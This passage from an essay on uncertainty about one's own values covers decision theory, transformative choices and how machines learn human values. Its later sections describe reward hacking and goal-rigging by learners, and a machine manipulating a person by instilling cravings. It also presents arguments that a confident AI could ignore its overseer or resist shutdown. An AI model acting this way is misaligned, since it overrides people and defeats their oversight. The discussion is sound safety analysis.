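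This is good advice if the 8 is her estimate of how much she wants the promotion. But wanting doesn't always follow belief, as Ashwell's example of flossing showed. The woman may be convinced that she overrates status and still want the promotion as much as before. If she reflects, she will stay in her present job. That job is worth 6 to her, which is 2 less than the promotion is worth by her present desires, but 1 more than it would be worth by the desires she would have after reflecting. The theorem doesn't determine which desires she should use to make the comparison.

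The condition restricts only the average, so she could be 90% sure that the promotion is really worth 7.5 to her, as long as she gave a 10% chance to its being worth 12.5. But she can't expect reflection to raise or lower her estimate on average.

For reflection to pay, the agent must also trust it. Someone who knows that everything looks pointless to her at three in the morning shouldn't lower her valuations at noon to match. Other people can also distort reflection, as can a machine that learns what people want from answers it influences.

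### Finer options or better knowledge

London and Mohseni claim that value refinement can't be reduced to gaining information. When the lawyer reflects, she gets a longer list of options and learns what they are worth to her, and we can test the claim by separating these two effects. The table shows the highest expected value she can achieve in three cases, with law worth 5 in each. With "finer options", she can choose between performing and teaching. Without them, choosing music gives her an even chance of either.

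| What music is worth to her | Neither | Finer options only | Learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 2, however she pursues it | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 if she performs, 3 if she teaches, as she already knows | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 for one and 3 for the other, but she doesn't know which | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

If music is worth the same however she pursues it, her whole gain comes from learning, as in Good's theorem. If she already knows that performing would be worth 9, her whole gain comes from realizing that she can choose it. If she doesn't know which option is worth 9, she needs both changes to gain anything, because separating the options doesn't help while each has an expected value of 6, and learning that she would love performing doesn't help if she can't choose it.

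In that last case, a lawyer who had listed performing and teaching separately from the start would gain the same 3 from free information, and Good's theorem would cover the whole gain. The theorem wouldn't cover the gain from noticing an option. But a lawyer who notices that she can perform, and already knows what performing is worth to her, learns nothing about how much she wants it. So for a single agent, the benefit seems to come from information and new options, and none of it comes only from learning one's values. Someone who agrees with Aronowitz that a person's values lie partly in how she divides up her options could reply that the lawyer's values already change when she distinguishes performing from teaching.

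In economics, Quiggin (2013), *The value of information and the value of awareness*, also separates the two kinds of gain, for a person who has overlooked a possible state of the world. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, but a farmer has never thought about drought. He plants a crop that yields 2 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, for an average of 1. If he thought about drought, he would plant a mixed crop that yields 1.4 in either kind of year. With a perfect forecast as well, he could always plant the right crop and get 2. Awareness is then worth 0.4 and information 0.6. If the mixed crop yielded 1.8 instead, awareness would be worth 0.8 and information 0.2. Quiggin proves that the two values always add up to the same total in such cases, so the more one is worth, the less the other is. This supports London and Mohseni's view that awareness differs from information, but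 the farmer becomes aware of a possibility about the weather, not about his own values.

Adding an option to a decision can also make information less valuable. If the lawyer discovered a career that was certain to be worth 10 to her, she would no longer have any reason to find out whether music was worth 8 or 2. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) proves that every piece of information is at least as valuable in one decision problem as in another only if the first is equivalent to facing the second together with a further decision, which is different from adding an option to the same decision.

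### The arborist and the baker

London and Mohseni draw their own argument that refinement is more than information from conflicts between people. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild, and both claim it. At first each sees only two options, to divide it or to fight for all of it and risk getting nothing. When they stop to think and talk, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds, to propagate the plant, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. If the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind, both do better than with half an orange each.

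It isn't clear that either person in the story learns anything about their own values. If the arborist knew all along that she wanted the seeds, she learned only that the baker didn't.

Their formal result concerns zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Information can backfire in a game, because an opponent may respond to the fact that a player has it. London and Mohseni let one player split one of two options into two variants, which changes both players' payoffs by amounts that average zero. Sometimes both players prefer the same variant, and the player who controls the choice drops the other one, to the benefit of both. They prove that the expected total payoff, which was zero, becomes positive in the best equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone.)

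This excludes games like chess and poker, whose rules make every gain someone else's loss. The theorem as stated excludes only games in which the players' payoffs always change in exactly opposite directions, but the proof also excludes games in which they merely tend to. That is a strong assumption about people who began as opponents. The theorem also concerns the players' total payoff in the best equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee that the player who reflects will gain. The warnings about information in games, however, concern the informed player's own payoff. To show that refinement succeeds where information fails, London and Mohseni would need to compare the two by the same standard.

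London and Mohseni model bargaining with John Nash's solution, which picks the agreement with the highest product of the two parties' gains. Suppose the seeds make up 80% of the orange's value to the arborist and the rind makes up 80% of its value to the baker. Half an orange is worth 0.5 to each. If the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind instead, each gets 0.8, and the product of their gains rises from 0.25 to 0.64. They prove that both parties can expect to gain as long as their tastes might differ, and that they gain most when their tastes are opposite.

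This proof assumes that neither party does worse under Nash's solution when more agreements become possible, which is not true in general. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival solution because Nash's lacks this property. In the orange example, suppose even a scrap of seeds or rind brings 40% of the value of the whole, and the remaining value rises evenly with the amount, so that half the orange is worth 0.7 of the whole. The baker cares only about the rind, while the arborist gives the seeds a weight of 0.2 and the rind 0.8. Cutting the orange in half gives each of them 0.7. If they bargain over the parts separately, Nash's solution gives the arborist all the seeds and about 29% of the rind. That is worth about 0.83 to the baker but only 0.66 to the arborist, who would have done better if they had not distinguished the parts. If each was equally likely beforehand to have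 either set of tastes, both would still gain on average, from 0.70 to about 0.74. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds in this symmetric case, even though talking about what they want can leave one of them worse off.

### When the weights between values are unsettled

A single person's values can also conflict. London and Mohseni consider someone who is committed to both honesty and compassion but doesn't know how to trade them off. Suppose a man is deciding whether to tell a friend that the friend's novel is bad. Telling the friend scores 8 for honesty and 3 for compassion, while silence scores 2 and 7. The man then distinguishes two ways of telling the friend. Doing it in front of guests scores 8 and −2, and doing it in private, with an offer to help, scores 8 and 8. The private talk is at least as good as any other option on both values, so he can choose it without deciding how to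 weigh honesty against compassion.

The theorem shows that refinement has some chance of ending a dilemma in this way, provided the agent's credences already leave room for such an option. That condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the chance may be tiny. Still, the advice is sensible, because people often agonize over two options when they could be looking for a third.

If no better option turns up, the man still has to weigh honesty against compassion. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in his 1986 book *Hard Choices* that a person's values need not contain a single ranking of her options. In the chapter *Value Structures*, he gives the example of Jones, who owes Smith money and believes in repaying debts. This commitment ranks paying by cash and paying by check above not paying, but leaves open whether one of them is better or they are equally good.

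Levi holds that the weights between values can be open in the same way. A person may lack the time to work them out, or there may be no unique trade-off to find. London and Mohseni add a moral reason for leaving them open, because some ethical theories, such as Kant's, forbid trading certain things off against others.

Levi's rule, roughly, allows any option that is best under at least one possible weighting of the chooser's values. Suppose Sartre's young man can stay with his mother, which scores 10 for family and 0 for country, or join the Resistance, which scores 0 and 10. He could also stay nearby and carry messages, which scores 6 and 6. Each option is best under some weighting, so Levi's rule allows all three. If further values that he holds in reserve don't decide the matter, he may choose any of the three. Schulz's rule would treat his indecision as ignorance. If he had a credence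 of 0.5 that only family mattered to him and 0.5 that only country did, the three options would average 5, 5 and 6, and he would have to carry messages.

This young man can't use Good's theorem to decide whether to reflect on the weights. The theorem requires credences about what he will find, and if the weights are unsettled, there is nothing for him to find. He might settle them by reflecting, but then he would be making up his mind. London and Mohseni's advice still applies, because he can look for better options even if the weights stay unsettled.

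### Choices that change the chooser

In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit describes choices, such as emigrating for good, that a person can't undo and knows will transform her beliefs and desires. She would judge the choice by the beliefs and desires she has now, but the choice will replace them, and she can't know in advance what the new ones will be like. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual notion of rational choice doesn't cover these decisions. She doesn't call the people who make them irrational, since there may be no rational way to make them.

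L. A. Paul's main example of a transformative experience is becoming a parent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains, Paul thinks that having a first child teaches a person what parenthood is like, which she couldn't have learned any other way, and can change what she cares about most. Some critics reply that a person who helped to raise a much younger brother already knows a lot about it. Others imagine a box that everyone who has looked inside reports being delighted by, though nobody can describe the experience. It seems reasonable to look inside on the strength of those reports. Paul answers that someone who relies on them isn't basing her choice on what the experience will be like, or on a value she has given it herself.

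Even if the critics are right that people can predict fairly well how satisfied they will be, their later satisfaction may not show what they wanted before. Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become "boring" after having theirs. He had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. His happiness doesn't show that he had secretly wanted that life, since his values may have changed.

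Bayes' rule explains why. Katherine has a credence of 0.6 that she wants a second child. Suppose 95% of parents are glad to have had their second child, whether or not they wanted one beforehand. If she has the child and is glad, her credence that she had wanted it should be

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.6,

the same as before. If only 70% of those who hadn't wanted a second child were glad afterwards, her gladness would be some evidence, but it would raise her credence only to about 0.67.

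The same problem affects judgments about nudges, ways of presenting choices that steer people without forcing them. One proposed test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the person approves of it afterwards. Richard Pettigrew discusses an objection by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that people may approve only because the nudge led them to a choice that changed their values.

Pettigrew proposes making such decisions by combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, on Cardiff University's blog, he compares this to deciding on behalf of a group, and he suggests that people may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them. Suppose a second child is worth −1 to Katherine now but would be worth +5 to her once she had it, and that not having one would always be worth 0. If both selves count equally, the average is +2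 and she should have the child. If her present self gets 90% of the weight, the average is −0.4 and she shouldn't. Paul objects that this treats a person's future self like someone else, and that it requires comparing the two selves' values, which raises the problem of a common scale again. Even if Pettigrew can solve that problem, Katherine could use his method to decide what to do but not to find out what she wanted when she asked.

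Ullmann-Margalit suggests that people can sometimes break a big decision into small, reversible steps. A woman might live with a man before marrying him, or teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. But Ullmann-Margalit also describes people who drift, making one small choice after another without noticing how much they add up to. The lawyer's trial year might show her that music had been worth 8 to her all along, or it might raise its value from 2 to 8. She would love music by the end of the year in either case, so to tell which had happened, she would need evidence from before the year began, such as how often she used to walk home past the music shop.

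## Machines that learn values from people who may be mistaken

A phone could have recorded how often the lawyer walked home past the music shop before her trial year, and a program could have used that record to estimate what she wanted. This would be value learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do and say. Most work on value learning assumes that people already know what they want.

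### The usual model

In reinforcement learning, an engineer normally writes the reward function, which says how much each situation is worth. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and infers her reward function. Inferring this requires an assumption about how her actions depend on her goals, usually that she chooses what is best by her own utility function, apart from random slips.

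Assistance games, which Russell and others at Berkeley introduced in 2016, add a machine that acts alongside the person. Her utility function sets the reward for both of them, but only she knows it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles behind these games. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

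The machine's uncertainty is empirical, unlike Katherine's. Its goal is always to give Katherine what she wants, and it is unsure only of a fact about her. But it shares one of her difficulties. If it has to act before it finds out what she wants, it must average over her possible utility functions, which requires a common scale for them. It avoids this difficulty if it can ask first and she knows the answer.

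Researchers still commonly assume that the person knows what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) says the human knows the utility function "by definition", and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the objective as "known to the human". The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) weighs whether a clarifying question is worth asking, but the user has a definite intent before the conversation starts. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change between rounds, though the person always knows her current preferences. These models suit people with a settled aim, such as booking a particular flight, better than people who are unsure what they want, such as someone wondering whether to have a child.

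### What the lawyer's choices reveal

Suppose a program observes the lawyer for ten years. It starts with even odds on whether law or music suits her better, and assumes that she knows which does and chooses it 90% of the time. Each year she spends in law multiplies the odds in favour of law by nine. After ten years, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one (9¹⁰).

She thought there was a 5% chance that music suited her, so she would have stayed in law whether or not it did. A program that models her beliefs can infer from her choices only that she thought music was unlikely to suit her. Ten years of choices provide little more evidence than one year would, because they all result from the same belief.

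The program's estimate of the chance that music would suit her should depend on how reliable her belief was. If people like her usually judge such things well, the estimate should end up near her own 5%. If the program has data showing that music suits half the people with her temperament, and that her family dismissed music as a hobby, the estimate should stay near 50%. In the first case the program would send her more vacancies at law firms, and in the second it might suggest an evening with the choir.

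### Modelling false beliefs and temptation

Some researchers have built specific kinds of mistakes into their models of people. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, imagine a woman who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. A standard program would infer that she prefers donuts or that she made a random error.

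They add hyperbolic discounting, which makes rewards count for more when they are close. In a simple version, a person divides a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. That person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these count as about $3.44 and $3.23. Similarly, the woman may prefer the café when she sets out but the donuts when she is at the shop door.

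The program models many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, how steeply they discount future rewards and how often they make mistakes. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them would probably have taken the observed route. In one test, a walker chose donuts on two trips out of three, and the program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without discounting inferred that she preferred donuts.

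Evans and colleagues also showed such routes to 120 people, who rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. This agreement is evidence that the program's explanations resemble people's. Because the walkers were imaginary, it isn't evidence that either the program or people can correctly explain what real walkers do.

The walkers are mistaken about whether a noodle shop is open or how they will act near a donut shop. Unlike the lawyer, they plan with their own true utilities. A modeller could represent the lawyer's case by treating "music suits me" as another fact she has beliefs about. The program could then infer her low credence, but it would need evidence other than her choices to determine whether that credence was accurate.

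### Helping someone who is still finding out

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who learns what she likes as she goes. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms. Here there are four, and each pays 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability. In each of 50 rounds, the person asks for an arm, a helper decides which arm to pull, and the person sees what it pays. The helper sees her requests but not the rewards.

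A helper that assumes a person already knows what she likes can keep her from finding out which option is best for her. Suppose the helper always picks the option she has requested most often, and she always requests the one that has given the best results so far. If early bad luck puts her off the best option, she stops requesting it, the helper never picks it, and she gets no new evidence to correct her mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that this can continue forever. They also prove that a helper can avoid the problem by trying every option occasionally, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise picking the one she has requested most, provided that she most often requests the option with the best record.

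They then trained helpers by computer and paired them with simulated people who learned in five different ways. The table shows how much each helper changed the person's total reward.

| How the person chooses | Helper models her learning | Helper assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks whatever has paid best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
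| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A helper that assumed she already knew what she wanted was worse than no help in four cases out of five. The biggest gain went to the person who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. This is a poor strategy for someone on her own, but it lets the helper infer exactly what she has just received. The helper also needs a correct model of how the person learns. The person in the first row gained from a helper designed for her and lost with every other helper.

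In another version, the helper could either pull an arm itself or let the person choose. The trained helper first pulled arms at random so that the person could learn what reward each gave. Then it watched which arms she chose, and finally it took over and pulled the one it estimated to be best. For the lawyer, this would be like the machine putting her in an orchestra for a year to see how she liked it. The simulated people did not object to this treatment and saw their rewards exactly, but a real person may object, and she may also misread what she feels, as the lawyer did with her nerves before a concert.

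### Why behaviour can't separate goals from errors

Each of these programs allows for the mistakes its designers thought of. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no program can work out both a person's goals and her mistakes from her behaviour alone, however long it watches her.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites.

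Seeing more hands doesn't solve the general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the program already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They describe her by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into actions, with all its biases. For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly her behaviour. Three extreme descriptions always fit:

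1. She wants nothing, and her habits happen to produce these actions.
2. She wants to do whatever she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational.
3. She wants to avoid doing whatever she does, and she always picks the worst option.

Preferring the simplest description, as scientists usually do with this sort of ambiguity, doesn't help here. One can measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The three descriptions add almost nothing to a bare record of her behaviour, so they are about as simple as any description that fits. Any sensible account of her goals and biases also has an about equally simple mirror image, with the goals reversed and the planner reversed to match.

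Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account must be more complex than the three extreme ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and all measures of simplicity depend on the programming language. But in any reasonable language, the mirror image is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

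A constructivist about utility, who treats a person's wants as only a summary of her choices, could argue that she can't systematically choose against what she wants. A machine built on that view would keep buying cigarettes for a smoker who wishes she could stop.

Asking the lawyer what she prefers doesn't avoid the problem either, because speech is also behaviour. When she says she prefers law, a program needs some assumption about when people are honest and when they know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as rational and no observation can supply them. If a program assumes that people choose well apart from random slips, it gets a definite answer, but the wrong one for the smoker and the lawyer. If it assumes a list of biases, as Evans and colleagues do, it can infer that the smoker wants to quit, but it will misread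 any error not on the list.

Assumptions could also come from people's judgments about who is being irrational, which often agree. But the agreement is only partial, and the judgments vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Examining how a person's brain reaches a decision might also help. If Alice's decision depends on a calculation from the cards, she wants the money, and if it depends on Bob's manner, she wants Bob. But someone would first have to work out which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

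### Means mistaken for ends

A program can also confuse what a person wants for its own sake with what she wants as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them better, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats vegetables only for her health.

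Marklund and colleagues show that this confusion can do as much harm as possible, even though a machine that values the means might be expected to move towards the end anyway. Suppose reaching some end is worth 100, and each step spent in the state just before it is worth −1. After reaching the end, the machine must wait about 98 steps before it can try again. Each round then takes 100 steps and brings 99, an average of 0.99 per step. Now suppose the machine has learned that the state before the end is worth +5, because people are pleased to see it get there. By the learned values, a full round brings 105, or 1.05 per step, while staying in the state before the end brings 5 per step. The machine therefore stays there forever, and its true average is −1 per step, the worst possible.

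A machine may keep repeating a means that is unpleasant or useless in itself when the means is easy to repeat and the end can't be reached often. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a program trained on people's judgments climbed the ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. A human therapist asks patients to hold off washing for a minute, then for longer. A machine that had learned to value the one-minute successes might go on producing them and never cure anyone, since a cured patient would give it no more one-minute successes.

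Marklund and colleagues prove that a common training method causes this confusion. The method shows people short clips of behaviour and assumes that people choose between the clips based on what happens in them. If people actually choose based on how promising the situation is at the end of each clip, then with unlimited data on single steps the program learns exactly how promising each situation is, but treats this as how good the situation is in itself. The proof that the result can be disastrous covers only the example with three situations. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for real systems, but the ladder is evidence that something similar happens anyway.

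*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a possible repair in which the program learns two functions and uses both to explain a person's choices. One function represents how good a situation is in itself, and the other represents what the person expects to follow from it. This should help with the person who eats vegetables for her health, because she knows why she eats them. It would help less with the law student, who doesn't realize that she is after her father's admiration. If the program asked her to compare a career in law without his admiration to another career with it, she might choose law because she falsely believes she wants it for its own sake, and the program would record law as an end.

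### Choices a person can't make

Learning values from choices is also difficult when a person can't compare the options. Suppose Sartre's young man, who can't decide whether to stay with his mother or join the Resistance, has to choose repeatedly and picks each option half the time. A standard program would infer that he values the two almost equally, so a small advantage to either should usually settle his choice. But if he can't compare them at all, a small advantage may leave him just as torn as before.

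Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a program makes a person choose between options she can't compare, her choices will look irrational, because she may choose differently when the same options come up again. This matters in practice because companies train language models on people's choices between two answers and usually don't let them decline to choose.

Their remedy is to let people accept more than one option and to fit several utility functions at once. In one example, an option scores 9.1 on one function and 8.88 on another, while a second option scores 9.47 and 3.05. Each is better on one function, so the simulated person accepts both. A third option scores 7.25 and 1.79, and she rejects it when the second is available because the second is better on both functions. The program recovered both functions fairly well from 100 such choices. However, the simulation assumed that she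 always knew which options she could compare, which is a kind of self-knowledge.

### Machines that influence what they learn

A machine that acts while it is learning a person's values may influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is easy and would bring a reward of 10, while success as a doctor would bring only 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants as much reward as possible will ask the mother, and is then choosing a goal rather than learning it.

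A learning process is riggable if the learner's actions can change the reward function it expects to end up with. Riggable learners behave oddly. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, for a total of 9, even though the reward for either career would be higher without that penalty. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the program avoided asking either. Without an answer, it gave each career half the weight, so collecting the banker's money counted as about 5, and asking would have reduced that to zero.

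A learner can manipulate its goal even if it can't change the probability of each possible goal. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a program plays chess as white or black, and the program gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can arrange to get the reward if its side loses instead. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, but the program will make the switch because losing on purpose is easy.

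The safest learning process is what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable, in which the right reward function depends only on facts that the learner can't alter. They give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, the instruction "do what the note in this envelope says in an hour" becomes "do what the note would have said if we had never switched you on", so the machine can still write its own note but gains nothing by doing so.

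In Katherine's case, the machine might be told to find out what she would have wanted in a year's time without it. It would then have no reason to show her pictures of newborns every morning. But if it helped her think more clearly and she changed her mind, her better answer wouldn't count either. Baker also argues that people sometimes settle what they want by judging that they want it. If so, Katherine might have settled it in several ways, and the year without the machine would show only one of them. Another drawback, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, is that people would have to work out a great deal in advance, because a process they can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

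Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine can have reason to manipulate a person even if it judges that doing so is probably wrong. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 by her present values. If the machine instead gave her an easily satisfied craving and satisfied it, the result would be worth 100 by the craving but only 8 by her present values. If the machine assigns just a 5% chance that the craving would express what she really wants, manipulation has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, which is more than the 10 from leaving her alone. This is the swamping problem again, except that here the machine can choose which desire swamps the others.

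### Whether a machine would keep deferring

One proposal for making machines safer is to have them be uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a machine can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and the machine switching itself off is worth 0. The table compares acting at once with waiting, at two levels of the machine's confidence that the plan is good.

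| Confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if she always decides rightly | Wait, if she decides rightly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the person overseeing a machine always decides rightly, the machine never does worse by waiting for her decision than by acting on its own, for the same reason that free information never hurts. But the advantage of waiting shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and if she sometimes makes mistakes, a confident machine does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which they think shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

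One model treats mistakes as random slips that become rarer as the stakes rise. The lawyer's mistake is systematic and persists at high stakes. If music suits her, a plan that moved her into it would gain her 30 units over ten years, but she would still refuse. With a typical slip of about one unit, the model gives that refusal a probability of about one in ten trillion, so a machine using it would conclude with near certainty that music didn't suit her.

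A machine with a better model would predict that she will refuse whether or not music suits her, so it would learn nothing about her values from her refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for such a response is never better than the better of the other two options. The machine therefore loses its reason to defer precisely when a person is firmly wrong about her own values. In practice, it could seldom be sure that she was wrong, and her refusal might reflect something it had missed, so it would still have some reason to wait.

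Critics object that the machine's reason to defer would not last. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between MIRI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, and CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley. Yudkowsky's side argues that a machine unsure what people want can do better than obey them, by studying them until it has learned all it can and then acting on its conclusions. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off today so that it can serve them better later.

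This would be harmless if the machine ended up with the right values, but all the possibilities it considers may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would accept advice about the colour but ignore objections to the paperclips.

Defenders reply that the fault there is in the machine's initial list of possible values. If the true values are on the list and the machine reasons well, it will resist being switched off only when switching it off would really be worse for people. They add that some doubt will always remain in practice, and that researchers could keep improving the list as machines become more capable. Critics answer that deference was meant to protect people from a bad list, because nobody knows how to write a good one.

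Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports the critics on this point. A machine that has run out of evidence can owe its confidence entirely to what its makers assumed about human error. If they assumed that family pressure distorts career choices, the machine might treat each of the lawyer's protests as another effect of that pressure.

She may want to choose her own career even if she chooses badly, which would be another reason to let her refuse, whether or not she knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model leaves out self-determination. A machine could count this wish among her values and treat overruling her as a loss. But it would have to learn how strong the wish is from her choices and reports, and she could be wrong about that too.

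## Whether rationality has anything to say about goals

If a machine overruled the lawyer, its makers could argue that it knew what she wanted better than she did, without claiming that she wanted the wrong things. On the instrumental view of rationality, wanting the wrong things is never a failure of reason. Hume wrote in 1739 that "reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". He added that a man who prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger is not reasoning badly. Hume thought a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, either that the thing desired exists or that the chosen means will bring it about.

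David Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, restates this in terms of decision theory. In his version, "passion" covers every desire, including calm ones, and reason regulates only belief, so our actions serve "our values according to our credences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise presents decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

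In debates about AI, the same view supports the claim that an extremely intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why such a machine might never give up its goal. An AI that kept making bad predictions about biology experiments would want to fix the fault, because good predictions make almost any goal easier to reach. But an AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would, by its own standards, see no fault in that desire, because having it would lead to more of those cheesecakes.

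### What correcting a belief about one's values changes

Suppose there is a fact about whether the lawyer would value music more than law, and an evening with the choir raises her credence that she would. If she then tries music, reasoning has changed which goal she pursues, although nobody has judged her wants. A person can therefore pursue the wrong goal because she has a false belief about her own passions, which adds a third case to Hume's two. Hume's followers can accept this case without much trouble, because the mistake is still a false belief.

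Error or uncertainty about one's own values can be hard to tell from a mistake about means. The essay by Yudkowsky and Soares describes someone who thinks she loves orange juice and then finds that she hates the taste of many brands. She could say that juice was only ever a means to a delicious flavour. Or she could say that she had thought juice very probably had high utility for her, and has now revised her beliefs about her real utility function. Both descriptions fit what she does. Uncertainty about values matters most for someone like Katherine, whose doubts might remain even if she had all the facts.

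The concession has limits. If the man who counts blades of grass already knows exactly what he wants, no further evidence about his desires will give him a reason to stop. Finding out what one wants also doesn't settle whether to act on it. A woman whose therapist convinces her that she wants revenge may also want not to be vengeful. Reasoning can help her judge which desire is stronger or find a way to satisfy both, but on the instrumental view it favors neither.

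How often evidence can show people that they are wrong about what they want depends on what wanting is. If people settle what they want by making up their minds, there is often no earlier fact about it for evidence to reveal. If their real values are what they would want with full information, almost any fact about the world could show that they are pursuing the wrong goals, and the rule that reason may not criticize ends would prohibit very little.

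### A man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who cares about pain and pleasure as most people do, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation on Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

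Parfit imagined a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and so prefers an agonizing operation on a Tuesday to a headache on any other day. His preferences can meet every condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If we assign the headache a utility of −1 and the operation a utility of 0, he maximizes expected utility by choosing the operation. Parfit still thought him irrational, because his preference depends on an arbitrary line. The man knows that the agony would be just as bad on a Tuesday. Parfit made a similar complaint about a man who cares about the suffering of anyone less than a mile away but not about that of people just beyond. Neither man is wrong about what he wants, so evidence about his own desires would not help him.

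Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that the case seems so clear only because we haven't imagined it in enough detail. She distinguished two readings. On one, as the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, the man's preferences change at the stroke of midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets having booked the operation. His earlier selves are then effectively at war with his Tuesday self, plotting to make it suffer. On the other reading, he remains indifferent all through Tuesday. He feels the sensations but doesn't mind them, so it is much less obvious that booking the operation was a mistake.

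Parfit's own description fits the midnight reading, on which an instrumental theorist can fault the man without criticizing any of his goals. On Sunday he would pay a dollar to move a headache from Wednesday to Tuesday and make it agony, and on Tuesday he would pay a thousand dollars to get out of it. Someone who knew his habits could take money from him every week. But this doesn't quite capture Parfit's complaint, because the man's choice seems no more sensible when he can't get out of the agony and so can't be exploited this way. The example is unlikely to convert either side. People who think the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it will side with Parfit, and people who think reasons depend on what a person cares about will side with Street.

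### Whether consistency is enough

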